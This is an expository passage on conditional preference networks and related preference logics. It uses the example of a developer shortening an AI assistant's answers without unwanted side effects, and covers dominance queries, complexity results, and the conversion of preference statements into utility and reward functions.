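The best of the 16 versions is therefore (150, 80, 90, 2), and the worst is (300, 70, 90, 5). The present assistant, (300, 80, 60, 2), is on the third rung of the ladder for length and disclosure and at the top of the other two ladders. The version the users requested, (150, 80, 60, 2), dominates the present one because it is one rung higher on the first ladder and the same on the others. But (150, 70, 60, 2) is shorter than the present version and sounds less expert, so it is higher on one ladder and lower on another,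 and the two are unranked.

### Finding the best outcome

Finding the best outcome in a CP-net is easy, because the work grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. Boutilier and colleagues call the method a *forward sweep*. It goes through the attributes with parents before children and gives each one its preferred value, given the values already chosen for its parents. For the assistant, the sweep sets length to 150 and tone to 80%, then disclosure to 90%, the preferred value for 150-word answers, and finally refusals to 2%.

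The sweep also works when some values are fixed in advance, because it can skip those attributes. The result is still the best outcome available. Any other outcome with the fixed values can be turned into it by going through the remaining attributes in the same order and giving each its preferred value, and no step makes the outcome worse.

If the developer fixes length at 150 words and sweeps for the best version, the users don't get what they asked for, though this looks like a natural way to handle their request. The sweep ignores the present assistant, so nothing keeps disclosure at its current 60%, and the result has 90%. According to their own tables, the users prefer this result, but the tables contain only what they told an interviewer. One reason to keep everything else the same is to limit the damage if such a record is wrong.

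Boutilier and colleagues describe a working system that behaves this way. A physician writes a CP-net for displaying a patient's medical record, which has six components. When a reader chooses how to view one component, the system fixes that choice and sets the others to their most preferred values given it. At first, the system hides the CT scan and the latest notes, and shows the latest X-ray in a processed form that marks out its regions. If a reader zooms in on part of the CT scan, the system also replaces the processed X-ray with the plain one and shows a summary of the notes. If the reader then hides the X-ray, the system also hides an X-ray from the previous year and shows that year's notes. If the reader asks for the whole CT scan, the system hides a graph and the summary of the notes.

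This is useful for a screen layout, since the physician wants the page to rearrange itself around what the reader is looking at, but it would annoy someone who wanted everything else to stay the same. The system holds the reader's most recent choices fixed, and the assistant's developer could likewise fix every attribute except length at its present value. The sweep would then have nothing to do, because the only permitted outcome would be (150, 80, 60, 2). If nobody can build that version, the method gives no second choice.

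### Making "keep" a preference

The developer can instead treat keeping an attribute as a preference. Tone, disclosure and refusals each get two values, "as before" and "changed", and the users prefer "as before". Length still has the values short and long, and the users prefer short. No attribute has parents.

The new labels let the developer state the users' preference for the status quo, which "shorter is better, all else equal" leaves out. Once "as before" is a value of tone, "as before over changed" is an ordinary ceteris paribus preference. If the developer can't avoid changing the tone, such preferences still rank a version that changes only the tone above one that also changes the refusal rate.

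A violation is an attribute that doesn't have its preferred value. The present assistant has one violation, its length, and the requested version has none. Each improving flip removes one violation, so one version dominates another only if the other has all the same violations and at least one more. Changing tone alone is therefore better than changing tone and disclosure. But changing tone alone is not ranked against changing disclosure alone, or against changing both disclosure and refusals, even though the last has more violations.

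This lets us count the pairs the statements rank. In a ranked pair, the worse version shares all of the better one's violations. With n attributes, there are three possibilities for each: neither version violates the preference, only the worse one does, or both do. That gives 3^n combinations. The two versions are identical in 2^n of them, which leaves 3^n − 2^n ranked pairs out of 2^n(2^n − 1)/2 pairs in total.

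| Attributes | Pairs of versions | Ranked pairs | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 65 | 54% |
| 10 | 523,776 | 58,025 | 11% |
| 67 | about 10^40 | about 10^32 | under one in a hundred million |

When a developer tries to be thorough by listing more attributes to keep, the statements rank a smaller share of the possible versions. Each further attribute reduces that share by roughly a quarter.

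The share of unranked pairs understates the problem, because those pairs include the ones that matter most. With four attributes, there are 15 alternatives to the present assistant. Only one is better, the version with short answers and nothing else changed. Seven are worse, because they keep the long answers and change something else. The other seven have short answers and at least one side effect, and the statements don't rank any of them against the present assistant. So if shortening the answers makes them sound less expert, the statements don't settle whether the developer should go ahead. They only help the developer choose among the short versions, by ruling out any version that has all of another's side effects plus at least one more.

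"Changed" is also a crude label. A fall in expert tone from 80% to 79% counts the same as a fall to 20%, and a rise to 95% counts as a violation. Users who only want protection against losses could use "no worse" and "worse" as the two values. CP-nets also allow more than two values, such as "as before", "slightly changed" and "greatly changed", in that order of preference. However, giving all four attributes three values instead of two reduces the share of ranked pairs from 54% to 37.5%, because there are more ways for each version in a pair to be better than the other on some attribute.

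### Two ways to say more than the users meant

A CP-net can imply comparisons that nobody intended. In the soup-and-wine example, fish soup with red wine ranks above vegetable soup with red wine. The first has the wrong wine for its soup, while the second has the right wine but the less preferred soup. Boutilier and colleagues point out that going against a parent's table is always worse than going against a child's. Soup therefore matters more than wine, though nobody said so, because the preference for fish soup has no conditions and also applies when the wine is red.

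The same thing happens in the assistant's first net, where disclosure depends on length. The version (150, 80, 60, 2) ranks above (300, 80, 60, 2), even though users with short answers want 90% disclosure and users with long answers are content with 60%. A nurse might reject that ranking. The nurse was picturing short answers with plenty of warnings when telling the interviewer that shorter was better, and would rather keep the long answers than have short ones with too few warnings. To record this with separate attributes, the developer has to make the preference about length depend on disclosure as well. The arrows then form a loop, and the guarantee that some ranking satisfies the net no longer applies. The developer could instead merge length and disclosure into one attribute with four values and ask the nurse to rank those values.

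Parents take priority only when one violation is compared with one other. In the larger dinner example, two violations lower in the net may or may not outweigh one higher up.

The other trap concerns things users say they don't care about, and a request to change one thing leaves many of those. Suppose users don't mind whether the assistant writes in British or American spelling. They do want dates to match, with the day first in British spelling and the month first in American. A developer might record the first remark as indifference, other things being equal, and make spelling the parent of date format. The tables then imply that:

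- British spelling with the day first is better than British spelling with the month first.
- British spelling with the month first is exactly as good as American spelling with the month first.
- American spelling with the month first is better than American spelling with the day first.
- American spelling with the day first is exactly as good as British spelling with the day first.

British spelling with the day first is therefore better than itself, so no ranking satisfies the net. Boutilier and colleagues describe this cycle abstractly, with two attributes A and B. They conclude that the person wants the two attributes to match, and isn't really indifferent about the parent when the child is held constant. These users would prefer American spelling when the month comes first.

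Indifference between two values of an attribute is safe if the tables of the attribute's children are the same for both values. If they differ, the developer can merge spelling and date format into one attribute, with the two matching combinations tied for first place. Leaving the spelling table blank also avoids the cycle, because a missing preference doesn't imply a tie.

### Adding importance

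*On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony, 2011) extends CP-nets to TCP-nets, which add statements about which attributes matter more. The T stands for trade-offs. In the paper's example, a man prefers black to white for both his jacket and his trousers. He must choose between a black velvet jacket with white velvet trousers and a white silk jacket with black silk trousers. His colour preferences don't rank these two outfits. If he adds that the jacket matters more than the trousers, the velvet outfit ranks higher.

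Formally, X is more important than Y if a better value of X is preferred to a worse one whatever the values of Y, provided that all other attributes are equal. This importance can also be conditional. A traveller who is giving a talk the next day might care more about the length of the journey than about the airline, but otherwise care more about the airline. Disclosure might matter more than length in a version of the assistant for hospitals, and less in a version for programmers.

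As *Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences* (2012) explains, users only need to state their preferences and what matters more, and software can arrange the statements into a TCP-net.

In the "as before" encoding, the statement "tone matters more than length" settles four of the seven open comparisons with the present assistant. All four short versions that change the tone now rank below it, whatever else they change. The opposite statement, "length matters more than tone", settles only one comparison, ranking the short version whose only other change is the tone above the present assistant. Versions that also change disclosure or refusals stay unranked. One statement can therefore rule out many side effects, but permission to change one attribute doesn't extend to changing others with it.

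Adding "length matters more than disclosure" still leaves the short version that changes both tone and disclosure unranked against the present assistant, and rightly so. *Importance-based Semantics of Polynomial Comparative Preference Inference* (Wilson, 2012) gives an example with three attributes weighted 4, 3 and 2. The first outweighs each of the others separately but not both together, because 4 is less than 3 + 2. Users could likewise care more about length than about tone or disclosure alone, but less than about the two combined.

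Ranking attributes by importance allows only coarse trade-offs when the attributes have many values. If length matters more than tone, cutting an answer from 300 words to 299 justifies any worsening of tone. Brafman and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of importance may be too strong in such cases. For a finer trade-off, they suggest merging the two attributes and ordering the combinations. With three lengths and five levels of tone, that means ordering 15 combinations.

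### Naming what may vary

A plain CP-net statement holds every other attribute equal. In *Extending CP-nets with stronger conditional preference statements*, Wilson relaxes this by letting a statement that orders two values of an attribute also list other attributes that are free to vary. Wilson's later paper gives the example of a car buyer who would prefer a Toyota hatchback to a Toyota saloon, irrespective of the colour. The two cars may differ in colour as well as body style, but everything else about them must be the same.

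For the assistant, a developer could write "shorter is better, even if the bullet points and closing summaries change". Tone, disclosure and refusals aren't on the list of attributes that may change, so they must be the same in both versions being compared. Of the languages covered here, this one fits the users' request best, because each statement specifies what "everything else" includes. If the list is empty, the statement is an ordinary CP-net statement. If the list contains every other attribute, any short version beats any long one, however bad its tone. If the list includes both tone and disclosure, they may also change together, which importance statements about pairs of attributes can't allow.

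Bienvenu, Lang and Wilson (2010), in *From Preference Logics to Preference Languages, and Back*, define a common logic for these languages. Following van Benthem and colleagues, they attach to each statement the set of things that must stay equal. A CP-net statement fixes every attribute except the one it orders, and TCP-nets need only statements that let at most one other attribute vary. Wilson's statements can let any number vary. The logic also allows "or" and "not", so a developer could write that if users prefer 200 words to 300, all else equal, they also prefer 150 to 200.

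In all of these languages, the developer still has to think of the attributes first.

### Changing one thing in an existing order

So far the developer has written preferences from scratch, but logicians have also studied how a request should change an existing preference order. Van Benthem and Liu, in *Dynamic logic of preference upgrade* (2007), call such a change an *upgrade*. It takes an order over possible worlds and a statement p, and produces a new order.

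One of their upgrades puts every world in which p is true above every world in which it is false, and keeps the old order within each group. For the assistant, p would be "answers average 150 words". If the users ranked (300, 80, 60, 2) above (300, 70, 60, 2) before, they still do, and the same goes for any two short versions. In this sense the upgrade changes one thing in the preferences and keeps the rest. But it is drastic, because the short assistant that sounds clueless, hides its doubts and refuses nearly a third of requests now ranks above the present one.

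Van Benthem and Liu also define a milder upgrade, which they compare to a suggestion. It only removes old preferences for worlds without p over worlds with p. Suppose someone is indifferent between taking a trip and staying at home, and a friend says "Let's take a trip!" Accepting the suggestion removes the judgment that staying at home is at least as good, so the person now prefers the trip. If the person had never compared the two, the suggestion has no effect, because there is nothing to remove. In the assistant example, the suggestion no longer puts the clueless short version above the present version, but it erases the users' earlier judgment that the present version was better and leaves the two unranked.

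A more careful upgrade would add only the users' stated preference for short answers over long ones when all else is equal, and keep every other old comparison. That isn't always possible. Suppose the users once liked long answers, and ranked (300, 80, 60, 2) above (150, 90, 60, 2), and that above (150, 80, 60, 2). They now prefer (150, 80, 60, 2) to (300, 80, 60, 2). Keeping both old comparisons would create a cycle, so the upgrade must drop at least one, and the request doesn't determine which.

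*For Better or for Worse* (van Benthem, 2008) defines a priority list as a sequence of desirable properties in order of importance. The better of two outcomes is the one that has the first property on which they differ. The drastic upgrade is equivalent to putting p at the front of such a list, but a new property can also go in the middle or at the end. Suppose the list is "tone as before, disclosure as before, refusals as before". With "short" at the front, the users want short answers even if all the other properties change. With "short" at the end, they want short answers only if the other three properties are unaffected, and otherwise prefer the present assistant. With "short" right after tone, they would accept a change in disclosure or refusals but not in tone. A complete list of this kind can rank any two versions, but only because it never lets several less important properties outweigh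 a more important one.

### What to do with an unranked pair

There is a good argument for leaving some pairs unranked, even though this is inconvenient for a developer who has to decide whether to release something. Boutilier and colleagues note that ceteris paribus statements don't imply how specific trade-offs should be made. If nobody has asked the users whether ten points of expert tone are worth 150 words, the developer would be making up any ranking of (150, 70, 60, 2) against (300, 80, 60, 2).

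A numerical score hides this missing preference. Suppose the developer scores each version by the percentage of readers who find it expert, minus a tenth of its word count. The short version wins, 55 to 50. If the developer subtracts a twentieth of the word count instead, the present version wins, 65 to 62.5. The decision depends on a weight that the users never saw. If the pair is left unranked, the developer can see that a preference is missing and can ask users, "Would you accept answers half as long if one reader in ten stopped finding them expert?"

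This works only if the developer doesn't treat unranked pairs as ties. Van Benthem distinguishes four relations between two outcomes: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The developer may release either of two equally good versions, but if the versions are incomparable, nobody has yet established that releasing the short one is acceptable. Cutting the short version from 150 words to 140 would break a tie in its favour, but an incomparable pair would stay incomparable because the short version's tone is still worse.

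A pair can be unranked for two reasons. In Boutilier and colleagues' theory, the user has a complete ranking and the net captures only part of it, so asking about the pair recovers a preference the user already has. Brafman and colleagues define preferences as partial orders, which allows for users who have no view about some pairs. Asking these users may lead them to form a view on the spot, and that view could depend on how the developer words the question.

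The main objection is that the statements may leave too many pairs unranked. Wilson's 2012 paper makes this point about recommender systems, where weak conclusions can leave a huge number of products that no other product dominates. With ten attributes, the "as before" encoding can leave as many as 252 of the 1,024 versions mutually unranked, and statements that eliminate none of them are little help in choosing.

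Wilson's remedy is to assume more about the user. The simplest version assumes that the user's ranking works like a priority list in which the next attribute to consider can depend on the values of the earlier ones. This yields more conclusions and takes much less computation. It settles the unranked pair in the larger dinner. The main course has to come first because the preference about soup depends on it, so the meat dinner ranks higher despite its soup and wine. The assumption doesn't help with the "as before" encoding, where no attribute depends on another and any of them could come first. If each of two versions is better on some attribute, one priority list ranks the first version higher and another ranks the second higher, so the pair remains unranked.

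The number of questions depends on how many versions of the assistant the developer can build, which is usually far fewer than 1,024. Three trained candidates and the current assistant make six pairs, so the developer has at most six comparisons to ask about.

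## Checking the statements and comparing outcomes

Before asking users about a pair of versions, the developer can check whether the recorded statements already rank it. That is one of four questions a developer might put to the statements:

- Are they consistent? If they contradict each other, no ranking satisfies them, and any answer based on them is worthless.
- What is the best version? This gives the developer something to aim for, but doesn't help in choosing between two imperfect versions.
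- Does the candidate dominate the present version? If so, the users' own statements imply that the change is an improvement, side effects included.
- Could the candidate at least rank above the present version? If no ranking that satisfies the statements puts it there, the present version dominates it, and the developer should drop the change.

Boutilier and colleagues call the third a dominance query and the fourth an ordering query. A yes to an ordering query is weak evidence, because it means only that the statements don't rule out the change.

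### Contradictory statements

If the arrows form no loop and every table is complete and free of ties, the developer can skip the first question, because such a net is always consistent. The nurse in the previous section lost that guarantee by making length and disclosure depend on each other. The nurse prefers short answers if disclosure is 90% and long ones if it is 60%, and in the disclosure table still prefers 90% with short answers and 60% with long ones. These preferences happen to be consistent. Short answers with 90% disclosure and long answers with 60% both beat the two mismatched combinations, and neither of these two winners ranks above the other.

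Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2008), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, illustrate the same pattern with a diner who wants red wine with meat, meat with red wine, white wine with fish, and fish with white wine. They point out that no net without loops produces these preferences, so banning loops would exclude some sensible preferences.

Other loops do create contradictions. Suppose another user wants long answers at 90% disclosure, so that the assistant can explain its doubts, and short ones at 60%. With the same disclosure table, 300 words at 90% is better than 150 at 90%, which is better than 150 at 60%, which is better than 300 at 60%, which is better than 300 at 90%. Because this chain ends where it started, no ranking satisfies both tables, even though each is consistent by itself.

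Exceptions can cause contradictions even without a loop of arrows. Haret, Novaro and Grandi (2018), in *Preference Aggregation with Incomplete CP-nets*, imagine Alice, who is looking for somewhere to stay in New York and prefers Queens to Brooklyn and Brooklyn to Manhattan. She later adds that she prefers Manhattan to Queens if the place is expensive. A person would take the second statement as an exception to the first, but in the formalism both hold at once, so an expensive place in Queens is better than itself. A developer who records "shorter is better" and later adds "with 90% disclosure, longer is better" has the same problem, and must limit the first statement to 60% disclosure.

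Such conflicts are harder to spot when they involve several statements. Suppose users make these three:

- With 80% expert tone, 150 words are better than 300.
- With 90% disclosure, 300 words are better than 450.
- With 5% refusals, 450 words are better than 150.

Any two of these statements are compatible. But all three apply to an assistant with 80% expert tone, 90% disclosure and 5% refusals, and together they rank the lengths in a cycle. Haret and colleagues' example has the same structure. The cycle can arise because each statement mentions only one of the three attributes that affect length, whereas a complete CP-net table has a line for every combination of those attributes.

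### Dominance as a search

To show that one version dominates another, the developer looks for a series of improving flips, each changing one attribute, that leads from the worse version to the better one. The search can fail if the flips are made in the wrong order. In the assistant's first net, users prefer 150 words to 300, and want 90% disclosure with short answers but 60% with long ones. To show that (150, 80, 60, 2) dominates (300, 80, 90, 2), the developer can lower disclosure first, while the answers are still long, which gives (300, 80, 60, 2), and then shorten the answers. Shortening them first gives (150, 80, 90, 2), which is the best version of all, so no improving flip leads from there to the target.

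Sometimes the search has to change an attribute and later change it back. Suppose the developer learns that users' preference about refusals depends on disclosure. When the assistant discloses its doubts 90% of the time, users prefer a 2% refusal rate to 5%. When it discloses them 60% of the time, users prefer the 5% rate, because they would rather the assistant decline a doubtful request than answer it without a warning. Length now affects disclosure, and disclosure affects refusals.

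An older version of the assistant is (300, 80, 90, 2), and a candidate to replace it is (150, 80, 90, 5). The candidate is shorter but refuses more often, and at 90% disclosure users dislike that. The two nevertheless turn out to be ranked:

| Step | Version | Why it is an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (300, 80, 90, 2) | |
| Lower disclosure | (300, 80, 60, 2) | With 300 words, users prefer 60% disclosure |
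| Raise refusals | (300, 80, 60, 5) | With 60% disclosure, users prefer 5% refusals |
| Shorten answers | (150, 80, 60, 5) | Users prefer 150 words |
| Raise disclosure | (150, 80, 90, 5) | With 150 words, users prefer 90% disclosure |

Disclosure is 90% in both versions, but the search must start by lowering it. Raising refusals first would make things worse, and shortening the answers first again leads to the best version. The proof therefore doesn't hold everything else fixed, even features that are the same in both versions. The intermediate versions are steps in the argument, so nobody has to build them.

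The result should also make the developer a little uneasy, because the users' statements imply that halving the length was worth the extra refusals, but nobody asked them whether it was. If this surprises the users, one of the statements is probably too broad. Showing them the chain lets them say which step they reject, which is more useful than a verdict alone.

For nets in which each attribute has at most one parent, Boutilier and colleagues give a method that never has to undo a wrong choice. It starts at the bottom of the net and sets aside any lowest attribute that already has its target value. It then improves a remaining attribute that has no improvable attributes below it, and repeats. In the example, refusals can't improve at first, so the method lowers disclosure. It can then raise refusals to their target value and set them aside. Finally, it shortens the answers and then restores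 disclosure.

### A cheaper test

The developer can answer an ordering query without a search by looking for attributes on which the two versions differ even though they agree on everything above those attributes in the net. If the candidate has the better value on one of these attributes, the present version can't dominate it. If each version is better on one of them, neither dominates, and the pair is unranked. For example, (150, 70, 60, 2) and the present version, (300, 80, 60, 2), are unranked because length and tone have no parents and each version is better on one of the two.

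The test doesn't always detect that one option fails to dominate another. In the larger dinner example, the statements don't rank meat with vegetable soup and white wine against fish with vegetable soup and red wine, so neither dominates the other. The only topmost difference is the main course, where meat is better, so the test shows that the fish dinner doesn't dominate the meat dinner. It can't show that the meat dinner doesn't dominate the fish dinner. Boutilier and colleagues prove that, for any pair, the test rules out dominance in at least one direction, and that this is enough to sort a whole list so that no option appears below one it dominates.

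They have online shops in mind, where a customer browses products in roughly the right order. A developer could sort candidate versions for review the same way. But the order isn't a reason to release the top version, since many of the versions near it may not be ranked against it.

### How hard the questions are

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with their size in the worst case. In the results for single nets below, "binary" means that every attribute has two values.

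| Question | Kind of net | Complexity | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best version | No loops | Linear | Twice the attributes, twice the work |
| Ordering, in at least one direction | No loops | Linear | The same |
| Dominance | Binary tree: at most one parent each | Quadratic | Twice the attributes, four times the work |
| Dominance | Binary polytree: no loops even ignoring the arrows' directions, and a limited number of parents | Polynomial | Work grows as a fixed power of the number of attributes |
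| Dominance | Binary, with at most one route along the arrows between any two attributes | NP-complete | A proof is quick to check, but finding one is as hard as any problem of which that is true |
| Dominance | Any binary net without loops | NP-hard | At least as hard as the row above |
| Dominance | General | PSPACE-complete | As hard as anything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time |
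| Consistency | No loops, incomplete tables | coNP-complete | A contradiction is quick to check once found, but may be very hard to find |
| Consistency | General | PSPACE-complete | As for dominance |

Finding the best version is easy because the forward sweep from the previous section sets each attribute once. Checking dominance is harder because the search has to reach one particular version and may have to pass through many others first.

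The figure for trees is quadratic because the proof is a series of flips, and its length can grow quadratically. Boutilier and colleagues construct a chain of n attributes, for odd n, in which the shortest series has (n + 1)²/4 flips. That is four flips for three attributes, as in the example above, and 2,601 flips for 101 attributes. Any method that writes out the series therefore takes at least quadratic time in the worst case. Bigot, Fargier and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks*, found a linear method that works out how often each attribute has to change without listing the changes.

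With several parents, an early flip can rule out a later one. Boutilier and colleagues prove hardness by encoding a logic puzzle in which each unknown is true or false. Each unknown becomes two attributes, both of which must move to their better values at some point and can't move back. Whichever moves first sets the unknown to true or false for the time being. Each condition in the puzzle becomes another attribute, which can improve only while these choices satisfy the condition. The target version dominates the starting one exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Attributes here have up to six parents. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (Lukasiewicz and Malizia, 2018) shows that three are enough for hardness.

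### Preferences as plans

The result for general nets comes from research on planning. STRIPS is a standard language for describing planning problems. Each action has preconditions, which must be true for it to have any effect, and effects, which are true afterwards. The task is to find a series of actions that leads from a given starting state to a goal.

The developer can rewrite any dominance query as such a problem, with the worse version as the starting state and the better one as the goal. Each line of a preference table becomes an action. For instance, "With 150 words, 90% disclosure over 60%" becomes an action whose preconditions are 150 words and 60% disclosure, and whose effect is 90% disclosure. A plan is then a series of improving flips, and the developer can use planning software to look for one.

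This translation shows that dominance is no harder than planning. To show that it is just as hard, Goldsmith and colleagues turned planning problems into nets in which one outcome dominates another exactly when a plan exists. Tom Bylander had proved in 1994 that planning in STRIPS is PSPACE-complete, so dominance is too. The result holds even if the net is known to be consistent.

These nets may contain loops. For binary nets without loops, Boutilier and colleagues left open in 2004 whether dominance is in NP, that is, whether every yes answer has a proof short enough to check quickly. A list of the flips isn't always short enough, since some nets without loops need a series that grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Lukasiewicz and Malizia still described the question as open in 2018, and Fargier and Mengin (2021), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based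 Languages*, list the problem only as NP-hard. *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021) gives a method that splits a query into queries on smaller nets and can answer some of them with a single check, but speeding up some cases doesn't settle the worst case.

*The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) lists dominance as PSPACE-complete for consistent nets, "cyclic and acyclic". This is easy to misread because it describes both kinds together, and the difficulty could come entirely from the cyclic nets.

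### Uncertain preferences and several users

Bigot and colleagues allow for uncertainty about the developer's statements by attaching a probability to each line of each table. The probability that one version dominates another is then the total probability of all the ordinary nets in which it does. If the developer has a separate net from each of many users, the probability of a line can be the share of users who hold that preference.

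For two versions that differ in one attribute, the resulting figure is exactly the share of users whose nets rank them that way. For larger differences, it can be far from that share because the method treats the lines as independent. Suppose half the users are specialists who want short answers in an expert tone, and the other half are beginners who want long answers in a plain tone. Half of all users then prefer the short, expert version to the long, plain one, but the probabilistic net gives one half times one half, or a quarter.

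Computing these probabilities is also harder than checking ordinary dominance. It is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, even for nets only slightly more general than trees. For trees, the difficulty depends mainly on how many attributes differ between the two versions, which helps a developer who set out to change only one.

The alternative is to keep each user's net separate and let the users vote, an arrangement called an mCP-net. Lukasiewicz and Malizia study two voting rules. One version dominates another under the Pareto rule if it ranks higher in every user's net, and under the majority rule if it ranks higher in most of them. Testing dominance is NP-complete under both rules for nets that have no loops and a limited number of routes between attributes.

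The rules differ more in their effect on a release. The Pareto rule protects the nurse who minds losing warnings, but it also lets a single user block a change if that user's statements don't rank the pair. The majority rule lets changes through over the nurse's objection. Under it, there may also be no version that survives every vote, and checking whether one exists is a problem in a complexity class above NP.

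### How much the limits matter

Computing time is hardly a concern for the assistant. A computer can immediately check every flip between the 16 versions in the assistant's net. Even 20 two-valued attributes produce only about a million versions, and an ordinary computer can search them all. The search can be hard only when there are many attributes and many dependencies between them. The "as before" encoding from the previous section avoids this search because it has no arrows, so the developer only has to compare the two versions' violations.

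The label "polynomial" can also mislead. Boutilier and colleagues cite a polynomial method for polytrees, but if attributes have up to three parents, the bound on its running time grows with the ninth power of the number of attributes. With ten attributes, trying all 1,024 versions takes far less time than that bound allows.

Laing, Thwaites and Gosling (2017), in *Rank Pruning for Dominance Queries in CP-Nets*, tested search methods on small nets without loops. For each size, they generated 100 random nets and ran ten dominance queries on each. The nets had three to ten attributes with two values each, or three to eight attributes with up to five values each. Their method gives every version a number that is always higher for a dominating version, so the search can drop any route whose number has risen too high to reach the target. Used alone, it beat both earlier methods they tested. For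 binary nets, the fastest combination paired it with a rule from Boutilier and colleagues that leaves lower attributes unchanged once they match the target. With a third method added, the search examined fewer versions but took longer overall. Random nets may not resemble those of real users, so the experiments are better evidence about which method to choose than about how long a real query would take.

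Laing and colleagues report an earlier finding that in fairly small binary nets, the longest series of flips has about (n + 1)²/4 steps, the same as in the chain above, or about 30 steps with ten attributes. Nobody has proved that this holds for all binary nets, and it doesn't hold in general when attributes have more than two values. Boutilier and colleagues show that with three values and some table entries missing, the series can become too long to write out in a reasonable time, even when the net is a simple chain. A developer who uses "as before", "slightly changed" and "greatly changed" as values, and leaves blank what users didn't mention, may therefore lose the guarantees in the table.

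The users' time is likely to become a limit long before computing time does. A complete table has one line for every combination of the parents' values, so an attribute with three two-valued parents needs eight lines, and one with ten needs 1,024. Partly for this reason, Boutilier and colleagues assume a small number of parents throughout their analysis of dominance.

Many long tables follow a simple rule. Suppose users want the assistant to leave out its closing summary if ten conditions all hold, and to include it otherwise. A CP-net needs 1,024 lines for this. Fargier and Mengin show that 11 statements are enough if each may mention only the attributes it needs. One statement covers the case where all ten conditions hold, and each of the other ten covers the case where a particular condition fails.

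But statements like these can overlap or leave gaps, and Goldsmith and colleagues prove that checking whether a set of them forms a proper CP-net is coNP-complete. Haret and colleagues deliberately allow gaps because they expect users to find complete tables burdensome and to want to refine their statements later. Until then, the gaps leave more pairs of versions unranked.

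## Turning the statements into a utility or reward function

Most planning and training software maximises a number. To use it, a developer has to convert the users' statements into a score for every version of the assistant, including versions that the statements don't rank against each other.

### Compiling the statements

*Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (McGeachie and Doyle, 2002) gives a method for attributes with two values. It starts by rewriting each statement as a pair of patterns. Each pattern fixes the attributes the statement mentions and has a wildcard for every other attribute. A wildcard can take either value, but the value must be the same in both patterns. The statement "With 150 words, 90% disclosure over 60%" has wildcards for tone and refusals, so it covers four comparisons.

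The developer then draws a graph with a point for each version and an arrow from the better version to the worse one in each comparison. The assistant's first net, in which disclosure depends on length, gives 16 points and 32 arrows. If the statements are consistent, the arrows form no loop, and the developer can read a score off the graph in several ways:

- Take the length of the longest chain of arrows leading down from the version.
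- Count all the versions that can be reached by following arrows down from it.
- Take the longest chain in the whole graph and subtract the longest chain leading down to the version.
- Put all the versions in a single line that agrees with every arrow, and score each by its position.

McGeachie and Doyle show that each of these utility functions is consistent with every statement, though the functions can still rank pairs differently when the statements leave them unranked. The table applies three of the methods to the assistant, with two different lines for the last one. The third method gives the same scores here as the first.

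| Version | Longest chain down | Versions below | Line with length and disclosure first | Line with tone first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested: (150, 80, 60, 2) | 4 | 11 | 11 | 13 |
| Present: (300, 80, 60, 2) | 3 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Short, less expert: (150, 70, 60, 2) | 3 | 5 | 9 | 5 |

The requested version scores higher than the present one in every column, as the statements require. But the short, less expert version scores the same as the present one in the first column, lower in the second and fourth, and higher in the third. Users never said whether they would accept that version, so its ranking depends on the choice of formula.

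The formulas differ even more on versions that appear in no comparison. Suppose every statement applies only to versions that reply in the user's language. A version that replies in Latin then has no arrows. The first method gives it zero, the lowest score, while the third gives it the highest score available, so an optimiser using the third method might well select it.

### Smaller graphs and free weights

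Measuring chains in the graph takes exponential time in the worst case. McGeachie and Doyle give four statements about four attributes that put all 16 outcomes in a single line, in the order of the binary numbers from 15 down to 0. Thirty such statements about thirty attributes would produce a line of over a billion outcomes. The example shows only that the graph method is slow, because a program could score these outcomes instantly by reading each one as a binary number. McGeachie and Doyle left open how hard the problem itself is.

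McGeachie and Doyle's companion paper, *Efficient Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (2002), splits the attributes into groups. A group is *utility independent* of the rest if users' preferences over its values stay the same whatever values the other attributes take. The method starts with every attribute in its own group and looks for pairs of statements in which a preference reverses when another attribute changes. For the assistant, the preference about disclosure reverses when length changes, so those two attributes go into one group, while tone and refusals stay separate. Three small graphs with eight points in total replace the graph with 16. The saving grows quickly with the number of attributes. Thirty attributes in ten groups of three need only 80 points, compared with 2^30 in a single graph.

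The total score is then a weighted sum of the groups' scores:

u = t₁ × (length and disclosure) + t₂ × (tone) + t₃ × (refusals)

Length and disclosure together score 0 to 3, one point for each step in their ranking, and the other two each score 0 or 1. Each statement becomes an inequality on the weights, and a linear programming solver finds weights that satisfy them all. Here the inequalities require only that all three weights be positive. The present version scores t₁ + t₂ + t₃, and the short, less expert one scores 2t₁ + t₃. The second scores higher if t₁ is greater than t₂, but the inequalities don't determine whether it is, so the solver may return weights that favor either version.

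Only a statement about a trade-off narrows the choice. Suppose users would accept more refusals in return for more disclosure, and a less expert tone in return for fewer refusals. If disclosure has its own weight, that weight must be larger than the weight on refusals, which must be larger than the weight on tone. The two statements conflict when refusals are considered alone, because the first favours the version with more refusals and the second favours the version with fewer. The method uses a constraint solver to decide which statement each group's score should follow, and the weights then have to compensate for the groups whose scores disagree with a statement.

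A compiled utility is therefore safe for checking that a candidate respects the statements. It is much less safe as an optimisation target, because an optimiser does not distinguish arbitrary weights from weights that users chose.

### From outcomes to single steps

A utility scores a whole outcome, whereas reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards for single steps. A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current situation and action, not on earlier ones. The agent maximises the expected total, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

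Rewarding each answer separately can encourage or discourage refusals, but it can't express some ordinary requests, such as holding the refusal rate at an intermediate value like 2%. Suppose version A of the assistant never refuses, version B refuses 4% of prompts, and the two are otherwise equally good. A third version flips a coin for each prompt and answers as A or B would, so it refuses 2%. Its expected score is exactly halfway between the other two, so it can't beat both. But users who want refusals to stay at 2% prefer it to both.

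The developer can avoid this by rewarding the new version for refusing the same prompts as the old one. This requires more than the users asked for, because it fixes which requests the assistant refuses as well as how many.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks *all* policies correctly. Requiring only that the right policy rank first would be too weak a test, since a reward of 0 for each action that policy takes and −1 for any other would pass it. The ranking of imperfect policies also matters because training rarely finds the best one.

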